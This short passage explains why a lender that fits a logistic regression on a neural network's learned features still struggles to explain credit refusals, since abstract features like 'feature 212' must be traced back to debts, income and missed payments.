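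A lender that took this approach with a network's ordinary features would find the result hard to explain to applicants. It could calculate exactly how much feature 212 lowered someone's score, but "feature 212" would mean nothing in a refusal letter. The lender would have to trace the feature back through the network to debts, income and missed payments, which is the problem it had before it added the logistic regression.
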